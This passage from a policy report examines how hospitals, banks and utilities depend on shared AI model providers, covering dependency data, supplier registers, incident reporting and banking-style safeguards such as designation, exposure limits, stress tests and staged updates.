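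| Error correlation between the main model and the backup | To judge whether the backup helps against wrong answers | Nobody, until someone runs both on the same cases |
| How often failures happen and how long they last | To turn a map into an estimate of risk | The provider for outages, and often nobody for wrong answers |

### One hospital's record

A filled-in record for an invented hospital might look like this:

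| Field | Entry | Where the hospital got it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Drafting notes for 600 outpatient visits a day | Its own records |
| Application maker | Company N | The contract |
| Endpoint and version | Model M, version 3.1 | Company N, on request |
| Behind the endpoint | Cloud host K, one region; chips unknown | Company N, in part |
| Criticality | 0.03 on the first day, 0.20 from the second week | One planned day without the tool, then a guess |
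| Replacement | Typing by hand at once, or a rival tool after ten days | The IT department's estimate |
| Backup model's errors | Repeated 6 of M's 20 serious errors | Both models, run on the same 400 old consultations |
| Outages in the past year | 4, lasting 11 hours in all | Its own logs |
| Known periods of wrong answers | 1, noticed after nine days | A pharmacist's complaint |
| Date of the record | 1 November 2026 | |

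The entry on the backup model is imprecise because it is based on only 20 of M's errors. The backup repeated 30% of them, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. The backup could therefore be quite useful, or it could repeat more than half of the mistakes it was meant to catch. With 100 errors and the same result, the range would narrow to between 21% and 40%. Since M makes a serious error in one consultation in 20, the hospital would need clinicians to check about 2,000 consultations to find that many errors, and to repeat the check when the provider changed the model.

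The outage figures have a similar weakness. Suppose the endpoint has gone three years without a day-long outage. If such outages happened once a year on average, there would still be a 5% chance of a run that long, so the hospital can't confidently rule out that rate. Combining the logs of 100 hospitals wouldn't help if they all used the same endpoint, because they would all have recorded the same outages.

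### What British financial firms report

The fullest published figures are for finance and come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full version. Third parties had implemented 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those that firms rated as highly material, meaning most important to their business.

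These two figures imply that a third-party system was about 1.8 times as likely as an in-house one to be highly material. The likelihoods had been almost equal in 2024, when third-party systems made up 33% of all systems and 35% of the highly material ones.

*Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that about 7% of systems were highly material, down from 16% in 2024, but that the number of highly material systems had grown. The number of highly material third-party systems must therefore have grown by more than half. Some of that growth may come from a change in which firms responded. The figures also mostly describe large users of AI, since ten firms accounted for 43% of all systems.

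The three largest cloud and computing providers had 79% of the relationships that firms reported. The top three model providers made up 44% of those that firms named in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), up from 18% in 2022. Both figures are based on counts, so a provider that supports one bank's payments has the same weight as one that helps another bank write its newsletter.

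Another survey, Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), gives the share of firms using each provider, which can make concentration look much higher than shares of mentions do because a firm can use several providers. Among industry respondents, 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. If each of 100 firms named two providers and 76 of them named OpenAI, OpenAI would have 76% of the firms but only 38% of the mentions.

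The Cambridge figures provide some useful information about backups. At least 33% of the respondents must have used both OpenAI and Google (76 + 57 − 100), and at most 57% could have. So between 43% and 75% of OpenAI's users already had some access to a Google model. But a bank that uses Gemini to summarise meetings may need weeks before it can use it to detect fraud.

Financial firms would struggle to supply some of the other items in the data list, even if a regulator asked. Wraight reports that 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they developed themselves. Most (81%) relied on contracts and providers' assurances. Only around half of the firms that completed the full survey reported ongoing monitoring, so many of the others might not know how often their models give wrong answers.

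### What the Financial Stability Board suggests counting

The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half of the respondents collected data on AI every year, and none collected it more often. Anthropic released, withdrew and restored Fable 5 within about three weeks in 2026, so an annual survey could easily have missed the whole episode.

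The Board proposes indicators for each of the qualities that make a shared provider dangerous. The last column is an assessment of what a model would still lack:

| Quality | What authorities could collect | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Registers of critical AI services; the number of critical applications from third parties; AI services listed in banks' recovery plans and in their maps of critical operations | How the damage grows as an outage goes on |
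| Concentration | The number of services, and of critical services, that rely on one provider or a closely connected group; market shares; suppliers further down the chain; exposure to particular countries | Whether customers of different providers get the same wrong answers |
| Substitutability | The cost and performance of rival services; the cost and time of switching; the number of competing providers; the number of firms whose AI comes from one company at several layers | Whether the rivals have spare capacity, and whether they share a host |

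Authorities have made the least progress on substitutability. The Board found "not much evidence" that they were evaluating it in depth. It suggests using public sources, such as leaderboards that rank models by test results, to compare the cost and performance of rival services. Leaderboards are easy to consult, but two models with the same score may make the same mistakes. A bank would also have to practise switching to find out how long it would take, because leaderboards don't measure that.

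The Board's most useful indicator for common-mode failure, listed in its report under market correlations, is the number of financial institutions that use each widely used model. The Board classes this as a proxy because no direct measure of how AI models interact in markets is available yet.

Firms also define "third-party" differently. Some that modify an outside model still report it as third-party, while others report it as in-house. A fine-tuned version of a shared foundation model can therefore be missing from the third-party count, though it may keep most of the original's faults. If British firms differ in the same way, the true share of systems that depend on an outside model is higher than 39%.

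### Supplier registers

European financial firms already file records closer to the hospital's. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts for computing services. Supervisors collect the registers and pass them to the EU's financial authorities.

Each entry gives the supplier, the type of service, the function it supports and the yearly cost. Where the function is critical or important, the firm also records:

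- how quickly it needs the function back;
- how hard the supplier would be to replace, on a four-step scale;
- whether it has an exit plan and has identified an alternative;
- the subcontractors that the service depends on, in order.

Firms identify suppliers by standard company codes, so an analyst can match the entries of two banks that use the same subcontractor even if neither bank knows about the other.

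The registers are much less informative about AI models. The standard list of services has 19 types, including software licences, data analysis and three kinds of cloud service, but no type for AI models. A supervisor could search for contracts with OpenAI, but a bank that used Claude through its general contract with Amazon might show up only as an Amazon customer. The registers also have no field for the model's version, so they would not have separated the banks that used Fable 5 from those that used Opus 4.8.

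The entries may also be of poor quality. In a 2024 trial with about 1,000 firms, only 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 of the authorities' checks. Half of the rest failed fewer than five checks, so many of the faults were probably easy to correct. But such checks are much better at catching missing codes than mistaken judgements.

Each firm also judges on its own how replaceable a supplier is. A hundred banks might each be able to replace a provider within a day, but not all on the same day. Supervisors could test this by adding up the workloads of all the banks that name the same alternative provider and comparing the total with that provider's spare capacity.

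Britain will start collecting similar information in 2027, when larger financial firms will have to file a yearly register of their material third-party arrangements, including those that don't count as outsourcing. The register should help officials decide which providers to designate as critical, but it could miss a tool that every bank uses if none of them considers it material.

### Incident reports

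A register shows who depends on whom, and incident reports show how often that dependence causes trouble. Under the EU rules, a financial firm must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. One criterion for a major incident is an interruption of more than two hours to a service that supports a critical or important function. From 2027, British firms will also have to report serious operational incidents in a standard form.

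If 40 banks reported an interruption at the same hour and named the same supplier, a regulator could recognise a common-mode failure within a day. After some years, regulators could also use such reports to estimate ρ for outages. In April 2025, the Financial Stability Board published the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange, a common format intended to make reports from different countries comparable.

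Incident reports will be much less useful for integrity failures. A bank can't report a fault it hasn't noticed, and banks that notice the same fault at different times will file reports that look unrelated, weeks apart. It would help if each report gave the model's version and the date the wrong answers began, as well as the date somebody found them.

### Hospitals and power companies

Health regulators collect a lot of information about harm to patients but little about shared suppliers. The US Food and Drug Administration requires medical device makers to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Software that only drafts notes usually falls outside the definition of a medical device, so a run of wrong doses in those notes might never be reported to the agency.

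A federal rule that took effect in 2025 required makers of certified patient-record software to give hospitals details of the predictive tools they supplied, such as the data behind them. The government proposed dropping the requirement at the end of that year. Even under the rule, the details went to each hospital separately, and nobody had to combine them into a map of shared dependencies.

The European Union's NIS2 cybersecurity law requires hospitals, power companies and water companies to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. They must also manage the risks from their suppliers, but the law doesn't require them to file registers like those of financial firms.

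Power regulators have detailed data on equipment failure. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, collects the start, end and cause of outages at conventional generating units of 20 megawatts or more. Engineers can use these records to estimate how often a type of turbine fails and how long repairs take. An equivalent for AI would list every interruption at every major endpoint, with its cause.

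The same organisation requires utilities to plan for risks from the suppliers of their more important control systems. Utilities show these plans to auditors, so the plans don't form a national map.

### Estimating the missing links

Banking researchers rarely have complete data either, so they estimate who lent to whom from each bank's totals. They usually assume that banks spread their lending as evenly as the totals allow, a method called maximum entropy. Another method, minimum density, uses the fewest links that fit the totals, because banks spend time and money on every relationship and so tend to have few.

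The same methods could link institutions to AI providers. Suppose a hospital, a bank and a utility make 50, 30 and 20 units of AI use, and providers A, B and C supply 50, 30 and 20. Under maximum entropy, each link is the user's total multiplied by the provider's total and divided by 100:

| User | Maximum entropy | Minimum density | Actual links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital (50) | 25 from A, 15 from B, 10 from C | 50 from A | 30 from B, 20 from C |
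| Bank (30) | 15 from A, 9 from B, 6 from C | 30 from B | 30 from A |
| Utility (20) | 10 from A, 6 from B, 4 from C | 20 from C | 20 from A |

All three patterns fit the totals exactly. Suppose A fails, and an institution has to stop work if it loses more than 60% of its AI. Under maximum entropy, every institution loses half of its AI, so none stops. Under minimum density, only the hospital stops. Under the actual pattern, the bank and the utility stop, and the hospital is unaffected.

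The lost volume is 50 units in all three cases because A supplies 50 units. An analyst can therefore work out how much AI use would stop without knowing the links, but needs them to find out which institutions would be hit, how badly, and whether they would then harm others.

*Filling in the Blanks* (Anand, Craig and von Peter, 2015) found that maximum entropy underestimated contagion among German banks and minimum density overestimated it. It suggested using the two results as a range. This is sensible when nothing better is available, but the true level of contagion can fall outside the range, as it does in the example. Maximum entropy can also overstate contagion, as *Assessing Financial Contagion in the Interbank Market* (Mistrulli, 2011) found for Italian banks.

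The broadest comparison is *The Missing Links* (2018), by Anand, van Lelyveld and colleagues. They tested seven methods of estimating links on 25 financial markets in 13 jurisdictions where the real links were known. No method was best by every measure. Maximum entropy puts a link between nearly every pair of banks, so it is bad at identifying which links exist, but it estimates their sizes comparatively well. A researcher therefore has to decide what the estimate is for before choosing a method.

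For AI, minimum density might be closer to the truth, since most institutions probably use only a few models, but it would still estimate too few links. Adding DeepSeek's 15% to the three shares in the Cambridge survey gives 183%, so the average firm used at least 1.8 providers.

A bigger obstacle is that the methods need totals, and even those are mostly missing for AI. Banks publish their total lending to other banks. A hospital may know what it pays for a note-taking tool but not how much of its work goes to each model behind the tool, and AI providers don't publish how much hospitals use each endpoint.

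Outages can reveal some dependence without any of these data. The Financial Stability Board cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that found robust associations between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, the variability of returns, and the gap between buying and selling prices. Researchers could similarly compare how long doctors spend on notes during an outage with how long they spend on ordinary days. They would need exact outage times from the provider and time-stamped records from the hospitals. This would measure how much a group of hospitals depended on the service, but only for outages of lengths that had already occurred.

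### Keeping the map confidential

A complete map would help attackers as well as regulators, because it would identify the endpoint whose failure would stop the most hospitals. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. The Financial Stability Board notes that financial institutions may hesitate to share details in public settings such as roundtables. Patient privacy is a smaller obstacle, since the invented hospital's record contains no patient data. The hospital needs patients' records to compare the two models, but it only has to share the result.

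Institutions can also calculate a total without revealing their own figures. Suppose three hospitals want to know how many daily visits depend on one endpoint, and their numbers are 600, 300 and 100:

1. The first hospital picks a secret random number, say 4,217, adds its 600 and passes on 4,817.
2. The second adds 300 and passes on 5,117.
3. The third adds 100 and returns 5,217 to the first.
4. The first subtracts its secret number and announces the total, 1,000.

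No hospital sees another's number, although the first and third could work out the second's if they colluded. Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2012) describe more secure versions for banks in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures*. Hospitals could add up criticality scores for each endpoint in this way, then use the totals to rank endpoints by the direct damage their failure would do. To model contagion, an analyst would also need to know which hospitals were affected in order to work out where their patients would go.

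### Should providers hand over usage data?

The Financial Stability Board observes that authorities' surveys generally leave out the AI providers themselves. There is a good case for including them. A few companies' billing records would cover thousands of institutions in one format and show the exact model version each one uses. Regulators could then update the map of dependencies every month without a questionnaire. Providers also know what no customer can find out, such as which endpoints share a data centre and how much spare capacity they have.

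But a provider can't see why its customers matter. A payment clearer might send a thousand requests a day and a shopping assistant ten million, so ranking them by usage alone would put them in the wrong order of importance. The provider also may not know who its users are. When a hospital uses a note-taking tool, the model provider's customer is the application maker, and if the application maker buys the model through a cloud company, the provider may know even less. Some customers also choose a service because the provider promises to keep as little data as possible about their use.

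Giving governments such data also carries risks. A list of every organisation's AI use could help an official pressure a company or favour its rival, and its theft from the regulator would expose every provider's customers at once. Financial regulators often lack the authority to demand the data anyway, since many AI providers are outside their remit.

These objections are strong against sharing prompts and answers, which a model of shared failure doesn't need, but weaker against sharing a short monthly file listing business customers, the model versions and hosting regions they use, rough volumes, and outage times. Regulators could keep the file under the same secrecy rules as banks' loan records and combine it with institutions' reports of what they use the foundation model for and how much they depend on it. To link the two, regulators would also have to ask application makers which hospitals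 they serve.

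## Which safeguards from banking regulation could carry over?

Knowing which institutions depend on which providers prevents nothing unless somebody can act on the knowledge. Bank regulators have several safeguards for institutions whose failure could damage others, and each has a fairly obvious counterpart for AI:

| Safeguard | In banking | For shared AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | Supervisors score large banks and apply stricter rules to the most important | Regulators oversee the most important providers directly |
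| Exposure limit | A bank may lend only so much to one borrower | An institution may give only so much critical work to one provider |
| Buffer | Capital absorbs losses | A tested fallback, or staff who can work by hand, absorbs an outage |
| Stress test | Banks calculate their losses in the same imagined crisis | Institutions work out what they would do if the same provider failed |
| Circuit breaker | An exchange halts trading after a large fall | Somebody stops a faulty model, or the provider releases updates in stages |
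| Exit plan | A bank plans how it could fail without a public rescue | A provider plans how to withdraw a model without stranding its users |

### Scoring the most important providers

The Basel Committee scores large international banks on five equally weighted qualities: size, links to other financial institutions, difficulty of replacing their services, complexity, and cross-border activity. A bank's score on each is mostly its share of the total for a sample of large banks. About 30 banks score high enough to count as globally systemic, and they must hold extra capital equal to at least 1% of their risk-weighted assets.

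A regulator could score AI providers in the same way. Suppose it gives equal weight to a provider's share of all AI use, its share of critical uses, and its share of the institutions that have no tested replacement. Provider P has 50%, 10% and 5%, for an average of 22%. Provider Q has 5%, 30% and 60%, for an average of 32%, so Q ranks higher despite having a tenth of P's use. But if the regulator gave 60% of the weight to total use and 20% to each of the others, P would score 33% and Q 21%. Bank rankings also depend on the choice of weights, and supervisors can use their judgement to add a bank that the score misses.

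Firms can also game their scores. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that some banks shrink their business at the end of the year, when supervisors measure it.

### Designation in Britain and the European Union

Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how much the supplier's services matter to essential activities and which firms use them, but it doesn't have to calculate a score. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can then make rules for the supplier and investigate it (HM Treasury, 2024). Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties* puts the designation process at around six months.

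The first designations came three years after the Act. *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (FCA, 2026) names companies belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which the three regulators began to oversee on 13 July 2026. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

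None of the nine is an AI laboratory in its own right. Google and Microsoft develop AI models, but the Treasury chose the first four as the largest cloud providers to British finance. The oversight also covers only specific systemic services, not a company's whole business. The regulators could question Amazon if its hosting failed and took Claude down, but Anthropic, which the Treasury has not designated, would be responsible for a defect in Claude itself. The regulators might still learn something indirectly, because designated companies have to manage risks from their own suppliers.

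The House of Commons Treasury Committee had asked for more in January 2026, when it called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. After the July designations, its chair, Meg Hillier, said the government might eventually need to consider specific AI firms too, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The Treasury expects to designate only a small number of companies, though the law sets no limit.

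Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) describes the duties and penalties for designated providers. A provider has to manage cyber risks, system changes and incidents, and deal openly with the regulators. If it doesn't comply, they can censure it publicly, impose conditions on its services, or bar it from serving financial firms. They seem unlikely to bar a cloud company, because barring Amazon from serving British banks, for example, would cause the disruption they want to prevent.

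The EU has a similar regime under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the law that also created its supplier registers. In November 2025 it named 19 companies as critical. *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (Muvija M and Young, 2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group and Tata Consultancy Services among them. No company on that list mainly develops AI models. European supervisors can inspect these providers and recommend changes, but can't force them to comply. As a last resort, national authorities can tell financial firms to stop using a provider's service. This threat is hard to carry out for the same reason as the British one.

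### Does designation make things worse?

A bank might treat designation as a seal of approval and check the provider less carefully. The Treasury anticipated this and wrote to the committee that designation implies no judgement on a provider's quality or reliability and that firms remain accountable for managing their suppliers. The regime is too new for anyone to have measured whether banks become less careful. In a few years, a regulator could check whether banks practise switching away from designated providers less often than from others.

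Designation could also entrench the largest providers if cautious customers came to prefer them, but it adds costs that smaller rivals avoid. The overall effect may depend largely on the fees. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that the regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to charge for their oversight. If oversight cost £9 million a year and the nine companies shared this equally, each would pay £1 million, which would be negligible for Amazon but might matter to a small payments company. If they instead paid in proportion to their income from systemic services, a company with 2% of that income would pay £180,000.

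Either fee would probably be too small to change a large provider's plans. A systemic bank's capital surcharge rises with its score, so the bank has some reason to become less systemically important. Designation gives an AI provider no comparable reason and is useful mostly for the information it provides. Financial firms seem to want that information. In the 62 responses to the regulators' consultation on the rules, firms asked for more accountability and information sharing, while providers wanted to limit compliance costs.

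### What binds providers outside finance?

Hospitals and water companies benefit from these regimes only when a provider happens to strengthen something that all its customers use. Britain plans a broader power to designate critical suppliers in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. A government policy paper, *Designating critical suppliers*, updated in March 2026, sets out the tests. The supplier must provide goods or services directly to an essential service or to a regulated digital or managed service, and must rely on network and information systems to do so. An incident affecting those systems must be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or on daily life. The regulator must also consider whether customers could realistically get the service elsewhere.

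The paper's example is Synnovis, a company that tests blood for London hospitals. A cyberattack on it in June 2024 disrupted more than 11,000 appointments and operations. The power concerns more than attacks. In the debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 12* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan spoke of a "compromise or outage" in a supplier's systems.

The word "directly" could leave a gap for AI. When a hospital buys a note-taking tool, the hospital's supplier is the application maker. A health regulator could perhaps designate that company but not the model provider behind it, unless the application maker or the cloud host is itself a regulated service. Some of the people debating the bill also found its treatment of AI unclear. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an amendment in which Baroness Kidron asks whether the bill's digital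 services include large language models and chatbots.

The government then addressed AI more explicitly. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 12 October that the government would set up a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents. A week later, the government proposed an amendment that would help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

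Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause much more broadly. On this reading, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and penalise those that refuse. A model's developer could count as a critical supplier just because an energy company uses the model. Smith objects that Parliament had little time to examine the clause and that regulation already delays British access to new models. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Those figures are a fair reason to worry about further delays, but they can't measure the effect of a power that did not yet exist. The bill was still before Parliament in late October, and the critical-supplier power also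 needs further regulations before it can take effect.

The EU's AI Act already applies to model developers in every sector. Since August 2025, a developer whose model poses "systemic risk" has had to test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents, which can include serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

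That threshold measures the computation used to train a model, not who depends on it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the threshold, while a model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same text would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above it. These results would be the same if every hospital in Europe ran on the smaller model and hardly anybody used the larger one.

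Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) make this criticism at length in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, arguing that research on systemic risk in finance concerns interactions, while the Act concentrates on the capabilities of the most advanced single models. Their framework includes the failure of one widely adopted model and the joint failure of several similar ones. They prefer the approach of the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies its strictest duties to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. The criticism seems right for shared failure, although the Commission can also consider a model's reach when deciding whether to designate a model that falls below the threshold.

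The United States has only partial safeguards of this kind. A 1962 law lets federal banking agencies examine companies that perform certain services for banks. Health-privacy rules require companies that handle patient records for hospitals to plan for data backup and for operating during an emergency. These rules cover a note-taking company and often its model provider, but they protect the records, not the quality of the model's answers. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. None of these rules limits how long a model may be down. The export-control order of June 2026 showed that the federal government can cut off access to a model within hours, but the government can't use that power to keep a model running.

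### Exposure limits

The Basel rules limit a bank's exposure to one borrower to 25% of the bank's core capital, or 15% if both are globally systemic banks. Two borrowers count as one if the failure of one would probably bring down the other. A limit for AI would need a similar rule for providers that share a cloud host.

EU financial firms must consider concentration before they sign a contract for a critical service, but neither Britain nor the EU caps how much AI they may buy from one provider. It isn't clear that a cap would help. Suppose 100 hospitals use providers A and B, and A fails:

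| Arrangement | Hospitals affected | Share of its AI work that each loses |
|---|---|---|
| Half the hospitals use only A and half use only B | 50 | 100% |
| A cap makes every hospital split its work equally | 100 | 50% |

The total amount of lost work is the same with or without the cap. If hospitals can keep their urgent cases going with half of their AI, the cap prevents serious harm at all of them. If they have to close when they lose more than 40% of it, the cap raises the number of closures from 50 to 100. Links between banks have much the same effect, absorbing small losses but spreading large ones.

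A regulator could instead cap each provider's share of a whole sector, which would force some institutions to use a model they didn't choose. Suppose the 100 hospitals each use AI for 1,000 decisions a day. The best model gets 4% wrong and the second best gets 6% wrong. If half the hospitals have to use the second best, errors rise from 4,000 a day to 5,000, which adds 365,000 errors a year.

Now suppose that each model has one bad update a year, which makes a further 30% of all its answers wrong for five days. If every hospital uses the best model, the update causes 150,000 errors. If the hospitals are split evenly between two models, each model's update causes 75,000 errors, so the total is the same. But as long as the two updates don't coincide, half of the hospitals work normally while the others are affected.

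The split could still be worth the extra errors. If harm grows with the square of the number of hospitals hit, because hospitals run out of neighbours that can take their patients, one failure of 100 does 10,000 units of harm and two failures of 50 do only 5,000. The number of extra errors also falls quickly as the models get closer in quality. If the second model got 4.2% wrong, the split would add only 100 errors a day. But the studies of correlated errors suggest that strong models share more of their mistakes, so the split would probably also protect less against long-standing weaknesses.

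Having hospitals choose different backup models seems a better compromise. Every hospital could use the best model on ordinary days, and regulators could discourage them from all naming the same backup. This barely reduces accuracy until something fails, and in Gupta's model, spreading displaced users evenly carries less risk than moving them all to a common backup. It doesn't help while a fault remains unnoticed, because nobody has switched yet.

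### Buffers

An institution that uses AI has no single buffer that protects it as broadly as capital protects a bank, so it has to prepare separately for outages and for wrong answers.

Financial firms already have some of these duties. Shelby explains that British operational resilience rules and their EU equivalent cover AI like any other technology, so a firm must map the AI behind an important service and test whether the service could survive severe disruption. In practice, a firm's AI specialists may check a model for accuracy and fairness while nobody plans for its loss, because a different team handles resilience and the two teams rarely share a register.

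Shelby proposes that firms extend impact tolerances to errors and decide in advance how inaccurate a model must become to count as having failed. For example, a hospital could run 200 old cases with known answers through its model each day and raise an alarm at 20 or more errors. If the model normally gets 5% of them wrong, chance alone would set off the alarm about once a year. The hospital would almost certainly notice on the first day if a bad update raised the error rate to 15%, but it would take more than a week on average to notice a rise to 7.5%.

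Because the test cases stay the same, the test would detect a change in the model but miss failures caused by a change in the hospital's patients. To detect those, somebody has to keep checking a sample of new cases.

In the earlier example, a note-taking tool saved each doctor two hours a day. If the hospital kept full manual capacity, with enough extra doctors on duty to replace the tool at any moment, it would use up all the time saved. If doctors instead worked without the tool on four days a year, each would lose eight hours, less than 2% of the 440 hours the tool saves over 220 working days. Those days would maintain the doctors' skill but would not add staff, so the hospital could cope with a short outage but would have to turn patients away in a long one.

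The Financial Stability Board's draft of 12 "sound practices" for AI, published in June 2026, recommends this kind of preparation. According to a summary by the law firm Linklaters, four of the practices cover the institution's overall strategy, accountability, risk management framework and ability to adapt as AI changes. The other eight cover how to judge the importance of each use, choose a model, manage data, explain results, monitor performance, maintain human oversight, handle cyber risks and manage outside suppliers. The practice on cyber risks includes using AI scenarios in tests and exercises, and the one on suppliers covers concentration and business continuity.

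The practices are not binding, although Linklaters expects supervisors may come to measure firms against them. Their larger limitation is that they address financial institutions one at a time, so a hundred banks could follow all 12 and still depend on the same model and the same backup.

### System-wide stress tests

In a bank stress test, the authorities describe a hypothetical crisis and each bank calculates how much it would lose. The Federal Reserve's 2009 test covered the 19 largest American bank holding companies and found that ten needed a combined $75 billion or so in additional capital. The result mattered because the government could require those ten to raise the capital.

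Tests of single banks can miss what happens when all the banks react at once. The Bank of England tried to account for this in an exercise with about 50 financial firms, completed in 2024. It asked the firms how they would respond to a market shock, combined their answers, and then asked how they would respond to the result.

The same design would suit an AI provider's failure. Suppose a regulator asks 100 institutions what they would do if provider A were down for three days:

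1. Sixty say that they would switch to provider B, and 40 say that they would work by hand.
2. The regulator asks B, which has room for only 25.
3. The regulator reports this to the 35 that B would turn away. Twenty of them now plan to hire temporary staff, all from the same agency.
4. The agency has staff for five.

Each plan looked reasonable on its own, but 15 of these institutions had no workable plan for the three days. Finding this out would take some staff time but no new technology. However, B and the agency would have to cooperate with the test, and a regulator may have no power over either. The government would have to organise a test that included hospitals, banks and utilities together, because no single regulator supervises them all.

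In its January report, the Treasury Committee called for AI stress tests in finance and accused the authorities of waiting to see what happened. The Bank of England rejected the charge, citing its scenario analysis and simulations. Hillier replied that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" and criticized mainly the Treasury, Reuters reported.

The Bank of England is studying AI, but the simulated markets it has described test whether trading agents sell together, not how many banks could keep working without a shared provider. Its Financial Policy Committee judged in April that firms had not yet deployed advanced AI, such as agents, in ways that posed a risk to the system, while warning that this could change rapidly. That would be a better reason to delay testing the loss of a provider if such a test were quick to organise, but the Bank's exercise on market shocks took about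 a year and a half from launch to final results.

### Circuit breakers and staged updates

American stock exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, they close for the rest of the day. They halted trading four times in March 2020. The pause gives people time to check information and find buyers.

Circuit breakers can also backfire. China introduced them in January 2016 and dropped them after four trading days, during which they closed the market early twice. One suspected reason is that investors rushed to sell before trading halted. If hospitals expected a regulator to shut down a model, they might likewise rush to switch to a rival model and overload it.

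Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports that members of the House of Lords want the government to have emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. The headline's objection is that British firms would still rely on foreign technology. A shutdown has a more immediate drawback for the hospitals and banks that use a model, because they go from having a faulty model to having none. An investor can usually wait 15 minutes to sell a share, but a hospital may not be able to wait for an AI system that sorts emergency patients. Stopping a model that has become slightly less accurate could do more harm than leaving it on with extra human checks. The threshold for a shutdown should therefore depend on what each institution can fall back on.

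A provider can reduce the need for shutdowns by releasing updates in stages, but only if each stage lasts longer than people take to notice a fault. Suppose 10,000 institutions use its model, and it releases an update to 1% of them for two days, then to 10% for two days, and then to everyone. If somebody notices a fault within 12 hours, only 100 institutions receive it. If nobody notices for nine days, as with the invented hospital's faulty notes, all 10,000 will have had it for five days by then.

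Releasing updates in stages also delays repairs. If the update closes a security hole, 99% of the institutions remain open to attack for two days and 90% for another two. Leytes's simulations have flaws, but their finding that slower repair does more harm is surely correct. A provider could make an exception for urgent repairs, but exceptions are risky too. CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 was meant to help detect new attacks, and the company afterwards promised to release such updates in stages.

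Britain's rules for designated providers already cover how they manage changes to their systems, so regulators could ask a designated cloud company whether it stages those changes. They have no such power over an AI laboratory that the Treasury hasn't designated. Institutions can get part of the same effect by staying on an older version for a while, if the provider keeps it available. In Kohli's simulated markets, varying when AI agents acted limited synchronised selling much more than adding providers did.

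### Exit plans

Since the 2008 financial crisis, large banks have had to write plans for their own failure, known as living wills. The evidence that these work is mixed. In 2016, American regulators rejected the plans of five of the country's eight most systemically important banks. When Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, the Swiss authorities had a plan for winding it up but arranged a takeover by UBS instead.

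For AI, both providers and the institutions that use them need plans. The EU requires financial firms to have an exit strategy for services that support critical functions. Its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, also requires cloud companies in general to let customers move their data to a rival. This right helps less with AI than with ordinary cloud storage, because moving a deposit to another bank or a file to another server doesn't change it, but a different model gives different answers. If a hospital wanted clinicians to check 2,000 consultations before it trusted a replacement, it would need 200 hours of their time at six minutes each. It could manage that with 60 days' notice from the provider, but probably not with a week's.

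In its own plan, a provider could therefore promise a minimum notice period and keep the old version running until users had tested the new one. It could also deposit a copy of the model with a trustee, who would let another company run it if the provider went bankrupt. That company would still need enough chips and people who understood the software, and thieves would have one more copy to target. These measures would not have helped against the order that withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026.

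### Do open-weight models reduce dependence?

An institution that runs an open-weight model on its own computers is protected against several of these failures. The developer can't switch off a downloaded copy or change it without notice. The institution decides when to update and can keep an old version for as long as it likes, which is an advantage for hospitals that fear another sudden withdrawal.

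However, some of the dependence only shifts to the institution's own engineers and to whoever makes and maintains its computers. If it rents those computers, it may be back on the same cloud as everyone else. When somebody finds a flaw in the model, no provider can fix it centrally, so every institution has to install the repair itself, and some will take months to do so.

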